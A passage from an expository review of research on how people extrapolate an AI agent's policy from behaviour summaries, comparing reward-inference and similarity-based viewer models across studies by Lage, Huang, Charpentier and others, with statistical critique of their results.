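Lage and colleagues picked these summaries because they showed high accuracy with a match and low accuracy without one, so the table illustrates how far a mismatch can lower accuracy, not how far it typically does. The choice was sensible for an experiment with people, who are more likely to show a difference if the summaries differ a great deal. The 0.44 in HIV treatment is far below 0.7, the lowest label on the color scale for the averages, although the shorter summary may account for some of that. On the board, where the summaries are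 the same size as those behind the averages, 0.20 and 0.24 are also below the lowest label, 0.3. With a matched summary in HIV treatment, the similarity-based viewer was the more accurate one in the averages, but here it is slightly behind, with 0.89 to 0.91.

### Which summary is the better bet

A designer who doesn't know how the viewer reasons can still compare the two summaries by their expected accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability that the viewer infers rewards, and assume that otherwise the viewer goes by similarity. For the HIV agent, the expected accuracies are

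$$\text{reward-inference summary: } 0.91\,p + 0.76\,(1-p)$$

$$\text{similarity summary: } 0.44\,p + 0.89\,(1-p)$$

The two are equal when $0.47\,p = 0.13\,(1-p)$. More generally, if $L_R$ is the accuracy that a reward-inferring viewer loses with the wrong summary, and $L_S$ the accuracy that a similarity-based viewer loses, the break-even probability is

$$p^{*} = \frac{L_S}{L_S + L_R}$$

This gives $0.13 / 0.60 \approx 0.22$ for HIV treatment and $0.39 / 1.10 \approx 0.35$ for the board. Above these values, the reward-inference summary is the better choice.

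For example, a designer who believes that three in four viewers of the HIV summary go by similarity should still choose the summary made for reward-inferring viewers, because its expected accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the similarity-based summary. This choice lowers accuracy a little for the similarity-based majority but raises it a lot for the reward-inferring minority. A designer who is completely unsure ($p = 0.5$) should choose the reward-inference summary for both agents.

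This advice is fragile, as a second set of figures from Lage and colleagues shows. They also scored the same four summaries on only the nine states that they later asked people about:

| Agent | Summary | Reward-inferring viewer | Similarity-based viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Reward-inference | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| HIV treatment | Similarity | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Colored board | Reward-inference | 1.00 | 0.11 |
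| Colored board | Similarity | 0.22 | 0.78 |

In HIV treatment, the similarity-based viewer now loses 33 points, up from 13, when given the wrong summary. The break-even probability rises from 0.22 to 0.43 in HIV treatment and from 0.35 to 0.46 on the board. The designer who expects three in four viewers to go by similarity should now choose the similarity summary for the HIV agent, because its expected accuracy is 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the other summary.

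With nine states, a single prediction changes accuracy by 11 points, so some of the change may be due to chance. But the nine states also differ systematically from the rest, because Lage and colleagues selected them so that the agent takes each action about equally often. If the agent prefers one treatment in most of the states it encounters, a viewer who usually predicts that treatment can score well overall but will score worse on a balanced test. This would explain why all four HIV accuracies are lower on the nine states. The relevant break-even value depends on whether the designer cares about the most common situations or about every kind of action equally.

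The two exceptions in the main simulations are extreme cases of the same formula. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring viewer loses almost nothing with a similarity summary, so $L_R$ is close to zero, $p^{*}$ is close to 1, and the similarity summary is the better choice for almost any mix of viewers. In HIV treatment, if the designer measures value instead of accuracy and uses four-state trajectories, the similarity-based viewer loses nothing with the reward-inference summary, so $p^{*}$ is zero and that summary is the safe choice. These results don't support a general rule in favor of either assumption.

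Expected accuracy also treats a large loss for a few viewers as equivalent to a small loss for many. A hospital that wants no staff member to be badly misinformed might prefer to compare the worst cases. For the HIV agent, the lowest accuracy over all unseen states is 0.76 with the reward-inference summary and 0.44 with the similarity summary. On the board, this comparison helps little because the worst cases are close, at 0.24 and 0.20.

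### Choosing examples for both viewers

Betting on one viewer makes sense only if the designer has to choose between two specialized summaries. In the seven-tile case, the choice between a summary with tiles 4 and 5 and one with tiles 2 and 6 has a break-even probability of 0.60. The designer doesn't need to calculate this probability if a summary with tiles 3 and 5 is also an option.

To look for such summaries systematically, one could put both viewers into the reconstruction objective:

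$$\max_{|T| = k} \; p\,\rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M_R),\, \pi^{*}\big) + (1-p)\,\rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M_S),\, \pi^{*}\big)$$

Here $M_R$ is the reward-inferring viewer, $M_S$ is the similarity-based viewer, and $\rho$ must be the same measure for both, such as accuracy. Lage and colleagues did not try this. One difficulty is the computation needed to run inverse reinforcement learning on every candidate summary.

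An easier method would be to produce a few dozen summaries for the same agent with the existing algorithms, varying the kernel, trajectory length and random filler, and then score each one with both viewers. When preparing their study with people, Lage and colleagues used scores of this kind to find summaries that worked for one viewer and failed for the other. A designer could use the same scores to find summaries that work for both. The earlier results suggest that this would succeed for Pac-Man and HIV treatment. The results for the board are discouraging, but every summary in that comparison had been chosen for a single viewer, and the seven-tile case shows that choosing summaries this way can miss a good compromise.

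The algorithm for similarity-based viewers often has several candidates that would leave the same number of errors. The designer could also have it break these ties by picking the candidate that reveals the most about the reward, which would have led it to tiles 3 and 5.

### Larger worlds and less exact viewers

The effects of a wrong assumption in these simulations may not carry over to agents with many more states. A 24-state summary covers 30% of the board, but a summary of a driving agent could show only a tiny fraction of the situations the agent might encounter. It is unclear whether a mismatch would then matter more or less. Suppose the row of tiles has 101 tiles instead of seven, with the goal in the middle. If the summary shows the goal and the tile to its right, the viewer who copies the nearest tile gets 49 of the 99 unseen tiles right (49%), compared with 40% on the short row.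 If it shows tiles 25 and 77, halfway out on either side, the viewer who infers the goal averages 86%, compared with 73%. Both viewers do better with the wrong summary than they did on the short row, and the break-even probability moves from 0.60 to 0.78, although neither viewer has changed how they reason.

In their slides, Lage and colleagues list high-dimensional states as an open problem because people can look at only a few dimensions at once. They ask whether the viewer model could help decide which dimensions to show. The simulated viewers, however, use all 25 features of a tile or all six biomarkers, retain every example, and apply their rule without error.

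The simulated viewers are also exact copies of the models that the algorithms assume. In the matched condition, even the length scale assumed for the similarity-based viewer is correct, which a designer could never arrange with a person. A real viewer who reasons by similarity would differ from the model in many small ways, so a nominally matched summary would still be partly mismatched, and the advantage of matching should be smaller than in the tables. The disadvantage of a mismatch could also be smaller, because a person who finds that the examples don't support one kind of reasoning can try another, while the simulated viewers always apply the same rule.

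## What people did when shown each kind of summary

To see whether real viewers behave like the simulated ones, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each person saw one of the four summaries. For the HIV agent, 37 people saw the similarity summary and 35 saw the reward-inference summary. For the agent on the colored board, 36 saw the similarity summary and 39 saw the reward-inference summary.

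The researchers left out Pac-Man because they thought people would already have expectations about it. For the same reason, they disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the biomarkers. They also expected fewer people to manage reward inference in HIV treatment, where it is harder to understand how one state leads to the next.

Participants read the instructions and had to pass a quiz on them. They then studied the summary, practiced on three predictions and made nine that counted. The summary stayed on the screen throughout. Each HIV patient appeared as a chart with six colored bars, and in the summary the agent's treatment was written above each chart. Participants who were shown the board saw all the tiles, with arrows on the ones in the summary. Everyone earned $1.50, plus up to $1 for good predictions.

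Afterward, participants described in their own words how they had chosen their answers. One researcher sorted these descriptions into similarity, reward inference and no obvious method, and a second researcher checked the sorting.

### The results in each domain

| | HIV treatment | Colored board |
|---|---|---|
| Described going by similarity | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a reward or goal | 1 person | 27% |
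| Accuracy with the similarity summary | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy with the reward-inference summary | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| p-value for the difference | below 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With the HIV agent, most people reasoned as the similarity hypothesis predicts. A typical answer was "Tried to match to a similar patient on the left". People also made about one more correct prediction out of nine with the summary designed for that kind of reasoning than with the other summary. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person with the similarity summary would outscore a randomly chosen person with the other one about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

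On the board, the choice of summary made no detectable difference, but how people said they reasoned did. Those who described a goal averaged 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who described going by similarity. One person in the goal group wrote, "I was trying to make the fastest path to a blue square." Lage and colleagues wrote in their slides on the study that "People reconstruct with IRL in the Gridworld", which is too strong a claim to base on 27% of participants. More than half of the answers were too vague to classify.

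The published test for the board lists only 37 of the 39 people who saw the reward-inference summary, without explanation. This is probably a misprint, because the appendix has answers from all 39, and the published statistic gives a p-value of 0.24 only with 39 people and a one-sided test. The paper calls the test two-sided, which would make the p-value about 0.49. Neither p-value is evidence of a difference.

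### What might explain the HIV result

Lage and colleagues conclude that matching the summary to people's reasoning can improve their predictions. The HIV result supports this, but the two summaries differed in more than the viewer they were made for. The similarity summary showed 12 separate patient states, each in its own box, while the reward-inference summary showed four trajectories of three states each. Three successive states of one patient probably look alike, so people who saw the trajectories may have had fewer distinct charts to compare with a new one. They also had to understand that the charts in a box formed a sequence. The first disadvantage comes from how the algorithm chooses examples for a reward-inferring viewer, and the second comes from how the examples were presented.

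The simulations had included reward-inference summaries made of single states. Showing one of those would have made the comparison fairer by giving both groups the same layout. Without a third group shown 12 randomly chosen patient states, it is also unclear whether the similarity algorithm found especially good examples or whether any 12 varied patients would have worked as well.

The result also depends on one pair of summaries and one set of nine test states, all of which the researchers picked to bring out a difference. The low p-value means that another group of people would probably show the same difference with the same materials, but not that the difference would appear with another pair of summaries, even for the same agent. Although the materials favored a large difference, people gained only 12 percentage points, about a third of the 33 points gained by the simulated similarity-based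 viewer.

The 78% figure is open to a similar objection, because the experiment made reward inference very difficult. The biomarkers' names were disguised, so people could not know which ones a doctor would want to raise or lower, and one participant complained of not knowing whether a bar was good or bad. Those who saw the similarity summary also never saw what happened to a patient after treatment, so they had almost nothing from which to infer a goal. A nurse who knows what the biomarkers mean might reason differently about the same agent.

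### Whether the summary changes how people reason

The appendix lists every answer with its classification and the summary that the person saw. Counting them gives this breakdown:

| Summary seen | Similarity | Reward or goal | No obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, similarity | 33 | 0 | 6 |
| HIV, reward-inference | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| Board, similarity | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Board, reward-inference | 4 | 12 | 23 |

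(The counts don't quite agree with the main text. They give 75% instead of 78% for similarity in HIV treatment and 19% instead of 15% on the board, and the two HIV groups come out as 39 and 33 people instead of 37 and 35.)

For both agents, people who had seen the similarity summary went by similarity more often than the others did, at 85% compared with 64% for the HIV agent and 28% compared with 10% for the agent on the board. The groups are small, and each difference is only borderline statistically significant. A plausible reason for the difference, at least in HIV treatment, is that trajectories show bars going up and down. The one person whose answer counted as reward inference had seen trajectories and thought that a drug served to lower certain bars. Three others who had seen trajectories wrote about outcomes or how the graphs moved, and the researchers classified their answers as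 showing no obvious method.

If the effect is real, it is a problem for the reconstruction objective, which treats the viewer's reasoning $M$ as fixed while the algorithm tries different summaries $T$. A designer who shows isolated states because people rely on similarity may be partly causing them to rely on it.

### Why the board summaries did equally well

If some people infer a reward and others go by similarity, one would expect roughly similar averages for both summaries, even if everyone does better with the summary that matches their approach. Each summary would help a different group, and the gains could cancel out. The overall comparison on the board is therefore a poor test of whether matching matters.

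A better test is to compare only people who reason in the same way. Lage and colleagues did this for the 20 people who described a goal, and again found no difference between the summaries. The group was small, with eight people who saw the similarity summary and 12 who saw the other. But the simulated reward-inferring viewer got all nine test tiles right with its own summary and only two with the similarity summary, and a difference that large should be visible even among 20 people. Among people who described a goal, seeing the similarity summary evidently hurt accuracy much less than the simulations suggest.

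Their answers suggest why. Sixteen of the 20 mentioned blue, usually as the place the agent was trying to reach by the shortest route. One of the agent's five actions was to stop, and it stopped on blue tiles. Anyone who noticed this had identified the most important part of the reward, and people noticed it with either summary. The simulated viewer can't rely on this cue and instead searches for rewards that would reproduce how often each color occurs in the examples. When the examples are isolated tiles, those frequencies may depend more on which tiles the algorithm chose than on where the agent was going.

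The people who described a goal were also less thorough than the simulated viewer. Only one mentioned ranking the colors, and nobody mentioned colors that the agent avoids. This is closer to the maze experiments of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in which people inferred a destination, than to inverse reinforcement learning with five reward weights. Someone who knows only that blue is good will send the agent straight across a −100 tile if that is the shortest way. This may be one reason these participants got only about six of the nine tiles right.

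### Whether people's descriptions can be trusted

The accuracies of 0.66 and 0.27 don't necessarily show how well two ways of reasoning work, because people described their reasoning after making their predictions, and the descriptions may partly reflect how well they had done. Someone who notices that the agent heads for blue will predict well and then have a goal to write about, while someone who looks for a goal and doesn't find one will predict badly and may say they guessed. Several of the vague answers fit the second case, such as having picked the most logical move or considered how the agent could get the most points. The 27% may therefore include only the people who succeeded at reward inference, with a larger share having attempted it.

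The averages fit this interpretation. If 20 people averaged 0.66 and all 75 averaged about 0.375, the other 55 averaged about 0.27. So people with vague answers did about as well as those who described similarity. The main difference in scores was between people who found the goal and everyone else.

The classification is also uncertain. The second researcher checked the first one's decisions instead of classifying the answers independently, and the paper gives no measure of agreement. Some decisions look inconsistent. Using the nearest tile as a guide counts as similarity, but following the behavior of the closest tile with an arrow counts as no obvious method. One board participant reported looking at "what it did before when faced with options it faces now", where the options were the colors of the tiles within reach. This answer is also unclassified, although it describes almost exactly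 how the simulated similarity-based viewer works.

None of the 14 board answers in the similarity category clearly describes comparing the surrounding colors. Half of these participants went by the color of the tile the agent was on, which is nearly useless for predicting its direction. The other half copied nearby arrows or followed the arrows' general direction, although the instructions said that only color mattered. Their low accuracy is evidence against these kinds of similarity, but we can't infer from it how people would do if they compared the surrounding colors.

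Other participants misunderstood the display in ways that neither model allows for. Some wrote about "other agents", apparently because they mistook the arrows for several agents' moves, and two tried to keep the paths from crossing or overlapping. In HIV treatment, one person looked for charts shaped like an upside-down parabola. A few people hardly took part. One wrote that they had basically given up, and another answered with a sentence about deontological ethics.

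The study's data could be used to check which model each participant resembled more, without relying on descriptions. With the reward-inference summary for the board, the two simulated viewers' answers differ on eight of the nine test tiles, so each participant's nine predictions could be compared with both sets of answers. The paper does not report this comparison. It would work less well for people who match on unusual features, but it could show whether those with vague answers were closer to one model than to the other.

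### The familiarity hypothesis

Lage and colleagues suggest that people may turn to similarity when a domain is unfamiliar, because participants did so more in HIV treatment than on the board. They leave this hypothesis for later studies, and their own study can't test it because the two domains differ in too many other ways. People can see all the board's states at once and tell where each step leads, but they can do neither in HIV treatment. The result therefore fits the researchers' original prediction about hard-to-understand transitions just as well. The two explanations would predict different things for someone who was very familiar with an agent's patients but didn't know what a drug would do to them.

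The research on habit and planning that led Lage and colleagues to consider similarity does not support the hypothesis that people copy when a domain is new. In the theory of Daw and colleagues, animals turn to habit after long experience with a task.

*Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf, 2024) gives an everyday example that makes the idea more plausible. A person learning a family recipe for tomato soup copies every step at first. With experience, they come to understand what the steps are for and can adapt the recipe when an ingredient is missing.

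Two later studies are relevant to the hypothesis. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) ran two experiments in which 162 people watched an agent in three simple grid games and then had to find the best path in new ones. The researchers had expected participants to infer rewards, but some participants commented that they had memorized patterns and matched movements to them. The researchers therefore classified the comments much as Lage and colleagues had, but this time two people did so independently and agreed on 79% of the comments.

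| | 2 or 3 demonstrations per game | 5 demonstrations per game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 32% | 68% |
| Similarity | 27% | 12% |
| Unclear | 41% | 20% |

Lee and colleagues think this resembles what the familiarity hypothesis predicts, since people who had seen more of a game were more likely to describe inferring a reward. However, commenting was optional, and the percentages come from only 17 comments in the first experiment and 30 in the second. More demonstrations also contain more information about the reward, so people may have switched to inferring it because that had become easier, whether or not the game felt familiar. The tutorials had also explained that the agent earns or loses points for certain events, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may have steered people toward reward inference in both experiments.

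The study by Ibs and colleagues is the closest to a follow-up, as it uses the same two simulated viewers and the same algorithms for choosing examples. Its 17 participants saw five routes that a robot had taken across a grid, where each kind of ground used an unknown amount of fuel. They then had to steer the robot to its target using as little fuel as possible, both on the same map and on a new one with the same fuel rates. The researchers calculated which simulated viewer was more likely to have produced each participant's routes, rather than asking people how they had reasoned.

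The reward-inferring viewer matched most routes better. On the new maps, the similarity-based viewer was the better match for only 19 of 224 routes, and 16 of those came from trials with more than seven kinds of ground. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that people copy when the reward is too complicated to work out. That hypothesis does not involve familiarity, which the study did not vary.

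Ibs and colleagues say their results differ from those of the 2019 study, where similarity was prominent only in HIV treatment. Only 15% of people described it on the colored board, which is much more like the task Ibs and colleagues used. Their instructions also asked people to find the route with the lowest total penalty, so participants already knew that there was a target and that crossing the ground carried penalties. A viewer of a behavior summary has to predict what the agent will do, even when it does something wasteful, and may not know that penalties are involved.

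The HIV experiment is the only clear case in which most people relied on similarity and did better with a summary made for that approach. It is based on 72 people, and no one seems to have repeated it. A direct test of the familiarity hypothesis would vary how much practice people get in the domain beforehand while keeping the agent and the summary the same. Lee and colleagues suggest more of this practice in future studies, but no published experiment appears to have used it to test the hypothesis.

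### Putting the viewer in the loop

Because people reasoned differently even about the same agent, Lage and colleagues argue for choosing summaries with a human in the loop. In their slides, they sketch a process in which the person tells the system what they think the agent's policy is, the system adds an example that should correct the mistakes, and the two repeat this until the person understands the agent well enough.

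The slides acknowledge that people can't answer questions at every step. A person who took the simulated viewer's place in the similarity algorithm would have to predict all the board's remaining tiles after each of 1,668 possible additions. Lage and colleagues therefore also propose using the person's answers only to find out how that person reasons, so that the algorithm could run a simulated viewer of the right kind. The quizzes of Qian and colleagues partly carry out the first proposal but not the second.

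Designers have been slow to give up the assumption that viewers infer rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, six years after the study, Choudhury and colleagues say that machine-teaching approaches to summaries typically use an IRL model of the student, and their own method does too.

A system that tried to identify a viewer's style might have to keep checking it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 15 people commented more than once as they went through the three games. Both coders agreed that eight of them kept to one style and four changed.

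## What other experiments show about how people extrapolate from behavior

Two years before Lage and colleagues' study, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) showed people examples made for viewers who infer rewards, and the results suggested that people do more than infer rewards. Their paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, aimed to help passengers anticipate what a self-driving car will do. The simulated car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane highway with one other car nearby, and must either merge into the right lane or drive straight on. Its reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from its starting speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The researchers set the weights to match a driver who is not overly cautious about other traffic.

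Their algorithm chooses which traffic situations to show from 21,216 possibilities, most of which are uninformative. When the right lane is empty, an aggressive car and a cautious one merge in much the same way. When another car is in that lane, the aggressive one may speed up and cut in front, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

### Viewers who infer a reward imprecisely

SCOT, the algorithm that Lage and colleagues used for reward-inferring viewers, assumes exact inference, meaning that the viewer rules out every reward under which the agent's behavior would be less than optimal. On the highway, every wrong set of weights that Huang and colleagues considered would produce a route at least slightly different from the car's, so an exact viewer can identify the right weights from a single example, even when the differences are too small for a person to see.

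Huang and colleagues therefore modeled viewers who still consider a set of weights plausible if it would lead to a route close to the one they saw. They measured the distance $d$ between the two routes in three ways:

- The *reward-based* distance is the amount of reward, according to the weights under consideration, that the observed route loses compared with the best one.
- The *Euclidean* distance is how far apart the two routes are on average, moment by moment.
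- The *strategy-based* distance is zero if both routes use the same maneuver, such as merging behind the other car, and infinite if they don't.

They combined these measures with two rules for updating beliefs. Let $\xi$ be the observed route and $\xi_\theta$ the best route under weights $\theta$. Under the deterministic rule, the viewer drops $\theta$ if $d(\xi_\theta, \xi)$ exceeds a tolerance $\tau$. Under the probabilistic rule, $\theta$ only becomes less likely as the distance grows:

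$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_\theta,\, \xi)}$$

The two rules are equivalent for the strategy-based distance, which leaves five different models. Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ and $\lambda$ without data from people. They expected people to benefit from several examples, so they chose the values that made the algorithm show the largest number of different examples.

They first tried each set of examples on simulated viewers, one exact and the others approximate. As expected, each viewer did best with the set made for it. The exact viewer learned the weights from any set, even a random one, but the approximate viewers learned very little from random examples. The sets chosen with Euclidean distance worked well for all of them. There was no such compromise in the simulations of the colored board, but it is easier to find one here because all these viewers infer a reward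 and none copies from similar states.

### Which examples helped people

In the main study, 161 people on Mechanical Turk each watched one of six sets of examples. Another 30 could not name the car's two possible goals afterward, so the researchers excluded them. The participants then saw six new situations, each with four possible routes, picked the route that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

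People did best with examples chosen by Euclidean distance and worst with those chosen by reward-based distance, but the effect of the distance measure was marginal (p = 0.07). This p-value is uncertain because the published test implies more observations than there were participants. The analysis may have counted people in the strategy-based group twice, once under each updating rule. The choice of updating rule made no detectable difference.

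The best single model combined Euclidean distance with the deterministic rule, and people scored higher with its examples than with the single example chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues take this as support for their main hypothesis, that a model of the viewer should allow for imprecision. But they picked this model from five after seeing the scores, and a standard correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.125. The difference in the number of examples may matter less than it seems, since that number barely correlated with scores across all the groups (r = 0.03).

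Another 28 people watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations. People shown the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The example chosen for exact inference seems to have been less useful than the random ones.

These results are unfavorable to both parts of the reward-inference method in the 2019 study. SCOT chooses its examples for an exact viewer. Lage and colleagues simulated a maximum-entropy viewer, which Huang and colleagues show is equivalent to their own combination of reward-based distance and the probabilistic rule, so it belongs to the family that served people worst. If that ranking is right, a reward-inference summary could fail even with people who do infer rewards, because the algorithm models their inference incorrectly. But the ranking is based on a marginal effect in one driving task. People may find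 it easier to tell an optimal route from a nearly optimal one on a board where each move goes to one of a few neighboring tiles than they do in driving.

The good result for Euclidean distance also makes the two hypotheses about viewers less distinct. A viewer modeled this way infers a reward by judging similarity. She imagines what a car with certain priorities would do, then judges by eye how closely the real car's route resembles it.

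### The missing maneuver

Huang and colleagues looked at individual test situations and found that people did well on maneuvers they had seen in the examples. People who had seen the car merge behind another car but never in front of one did badly in situations where it merges in front, and worse than people who had seen neither maneuver. Apparently, those who had seen only merges behind concluded that the car always merges that way.

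The researchers turned this observation into a count of "helpful" examples. If a set contains $x$ examples of the maneuver in the test and $y$ of its opposite, the count is $x$ when $x$ is above zero and $-y$ otherwise:

| Examples of merging behind | Examples of merging in front | Count for a test of merging in front |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

This count correlated very strongly with people's scores (0.83), but the researchers devised the count after seeing the pattern in the same data. The correlation is also between group averages, which hide most of the variation among individuals.

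The next experiment tested the idea on new participants. Highway situations fall into four classes with two maneuvers each, and the revised algorithm tries to show all eight maneuvers. It first picks examples that make the right weights more probable. When further examples would add little, it adds the most informative example of each maneuver not yet shown. One group saw the algorithm's examples, and another saw one random example of each maneuver. The two groups had 53 people in total, after exclusions.

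| Examples | Difference from random examples |
|---|---|
| Best viewer model | Better, p = 0.23 |
| Random, but covering every maneuver | Better, p = 0.159 |
| Best viewer model, covering every maneuver | Better, p = 0.049 |

Only the combination was significantly better than random examples, and it would not remain significant after a correction for three comparisons. The table doesn't directly compare the last two rows, so it can't show that the viewer model adds anything to coverage. In the overall analysis, Huang and colleagues report a marginal benefit of coverage (p = 0.07). They print a test statistic of F = 1.82, which would give a p-value of about 0.18. A t of 1.82 would give 0.07, so they may have mislabeled the statistic. The four groups in this analysis also came from three separate rounds of recruitment.

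Even on this evidence, a designer who shows a car yielding should also show it not yielding, if it ever does that, because adding the second example takes little effort.

### What the coverage effect says about viewers

A viewer who had inferred the car's weights would not need to see every maneuver, since she could work out the missing ones. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that reward inference alone does not fully describe how people extrapolate. They suggest three alternatives. People may learn the policy directly, as a similarity-based viewer does, or infer a reward from a richer set of features than the model contains. People may instead predict the maneuver first and then the exact route, and they would need an example of each maneuver to do the first step.

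The similarity hypothesis explains the effect well. A viewer who has only seen the agent merge behind another car expects it to do the same in every merging situation. A viewer who has seen no merging has no similar example to copy, so they guess and are sometimes right.

However, flawless reward inference can produce the same effect when the examples leave some uncertainty. Suppose the car merges in front whenever the gap is at least some minimum length, which reflects how much weight its reward gives to distance. The viewer considers minimums of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 meters equally likely, and the true minimum is 30. The test gap is 40 meters, so the car merges in front.

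| Examples seen | Lengths still possible | Probability of the true length | Probability she gives to "in front" at 40 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 60 | 17% | 67% |
| Merges behind at 20 meters | 30 to 60 | 25% | 50% |
| The same, and merges in front at 30 meters | 30 | 100% | 100% |

The first example brings her closer to the true length but makes her prediction worse. Huang and colleagues' algorithm maximizes the probability in the third column, while their test measures something closer to the fourth. The reconstruction objective would avoid this mismatch because it scores predictions directly. The coverage effect is therefore good evidence that viewers are less precise than Huang and colleagues assumed in their models, but weaker evidence against reward inference itself.

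Viewers may also have assumed that the examples were typical of the car's behavior. Someone who sees three merges behind and none in front could reasonably conclude that merging in front is rare. The wording of the test, which asked viewers to match a driving style, may also have encouraged them to look for the maneuver they had already seen.

Some of the effect may come from the scoring, which weights answers by confidence. If people who have seen no merges guess, they are right a quarter of the time, and with a confidence of 2 they average −1. If examples of only one maneuver raise their confidence to 6 without changing how often they are right, their average falls to −3.

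The data could help separate the first two explanations. If viewers who see the car merge cautiously infer that it values distance, they should also expect more caution in other situations, such as when a slower car is ahead. If they copy from similar situations instead, only their predictions about merging should change. Huang and colleagues report how examples affected predictions within each class of situation, but not across classes.

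### Copying and goal inference in the same person

Research on observational learning offers a more controlled comparison. Psychologists in this field distinguish *imitation* (repeating what another person did) from *emulation* (inferring the person's goal and acting on it). In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) built a task in which the two lead to different choices.

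Participants see three slot machines that pay out green, red or blue tokens. Only one color is worth money at any time, and the valuable color changes without notice. Participants don't know which color is valuable, but a partner does. Each machine displays its chances of paying out each color, and on every trial one machine is out of order. Participants watch the partner choose on two thirds of the trials and choose for themselves on the rest.

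Suppose the left machine pays out 75% green, 20% blue and 5% red, the middle one 75% blue, 20% red and 5% green, and the right one 75% red, 20% green and 5% blue.

| Trial | Machines that work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left and middle | The partner chooses left, which makes sense only if green is valuable |
| 2 | Middle and right | The partner chooses right, the better of the two for green |
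| 3 | Left and right | The participant chooses |

On trial 3, someone who copies the partner's latest choice picks the right-hand machine, while someone who has inferred that green is valuable picks the left-hand one, which gives green far more often.

Two groups of 30 people each completed 240 trials in a brain scanner. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first group and before testing the second. In both groups, the partner's past actions and the inferred color each helped to predict what people chose. The researchers then fitted models to some participants and used them to predict the choices of others:

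| Model | Correct predictions, first group | Correct predictions, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference only (best version) | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Copying only (best version) | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| A mix that favors the more reliable strategy | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Goal inference, with copying of the latest action when inference is unreliable | 76.5% | 76.2% |

Both mixed models predict better than either strategy alone. The first weights each strategy by how reliable its predictions currently are. Charpentier and colleagues devised the second after seeing the results of both groups, partly because the brain signals they expected for copying in the first model did not replicate. The second model is simpler and predicts at least as well, but it still needs to be tested on new people.

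The comparison between the single strategies is less clear. Copying predicted more choices correctly, but goal inference did better on a measure based on the probability each model assigned to the choices. Anyone who classifies viewers by which simulated viewer they resemble more may therefore get different answers depending on how they measure resemblance.

To see what moves people from one strategy to the other, the researchers varied how often the valuable color changed and how clearly the machines differed. In the clear version, the chances on each machine were 75%, 20% and 5%, as in the example above. In the unclear version, they were 50%, 30% and 20%. The two groups showed the same pattern in which strategy described people better:

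| | Valuable color changes once in 30 trials | Valuable color changes five times in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Machines differ clearly | Goal inference | Goal inference |
| Machines differ less | Copying | No difference |

People copied moderately more when the goal was hard to use and the partner's actions were consistent. In the first group, the model's average weight on goal inference was 0.60 in the condition that should favor goal inference most and 0.47 in the condition that should favor it least. In the second group, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43. The model behind these weights already assumes such shifts, but comparing the two single-strategy models in the table above leads to the same conclusion.

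The published comparison did not include a fixed-mixture model, in which a person copies on a constant share of trials. The good fit of the mixed models therefore shows mainly that people use both strategies. The evidence that people change how often they use each one comes from comparing the conditions.

### Differences between people

Participants in the slot-machine task varied more from person to person than between conditions. In the first group, the average weights in the two conditions differed by 0.13, while the standard deviation among people within each condition was about 0.25.

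A later study, summarized in *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), looked at these differences directly in more than 1,000 online participants. The researchers used five models: copying, goal inference, a fixed mixture of the two, a mixture that changes with the reliability of each strategy, and no learning from the partner. They used these to sort participants into copying, goal-inference, mixed-strategy and no-learning groups. The no-learning group matters for behavior summaries too, because some participants in the 2019 study had plainly given up or misunderstood the display.

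The changing mixture in this study includes each person's bias toward goal inference, which is separate from how reliable each strategy currently is. People with more autism-like traits had a smaller bias. Average trait scores were lowest in the group that inferred goals and highest in the group that didn't learn. Wu (2026) reports in *Large-Scale Computational Phenotyping of Social Cognition in Autism* that these traits were associated with weaker goal inference but not with weaker copying, and that social anxiety did not show the same association. Participants came from the general population, so the findings concern traits that everyone has to some degree, not differences between people with and without a diagnosis.

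The personal bias is more useful to the designer of a summary than its connection with autism. It suggests describing a viewer by a starting tendency and a sensitivity to how well each strategy is working. The systems that quiz viewers between examples track neither. But estimating both traits in the original task took 80 choices per person, after 160 observations, far more than someone would tolerate before reading a one-page summary.

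### Whether the viewer thinks the agent plans

A viewer can also predict that an agent will repeat itself because she believes it acts out of habit. Her prediction would look like copying, although it comes from a theory about the agent. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested when people expect someone to repeat a habit. In the first experiment, 264 people looked at a map and watched someone take the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. Then a new shortcut opened, and participants predicted his route.

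After two trips, 94% expected him to take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% still did. The difference is statistically significant, but the high percentages are more informative here because every example showed the old route, and a viewer who only copied would have predicted that route. As in the maze experiments of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, people expected an efficient route to a known destination.

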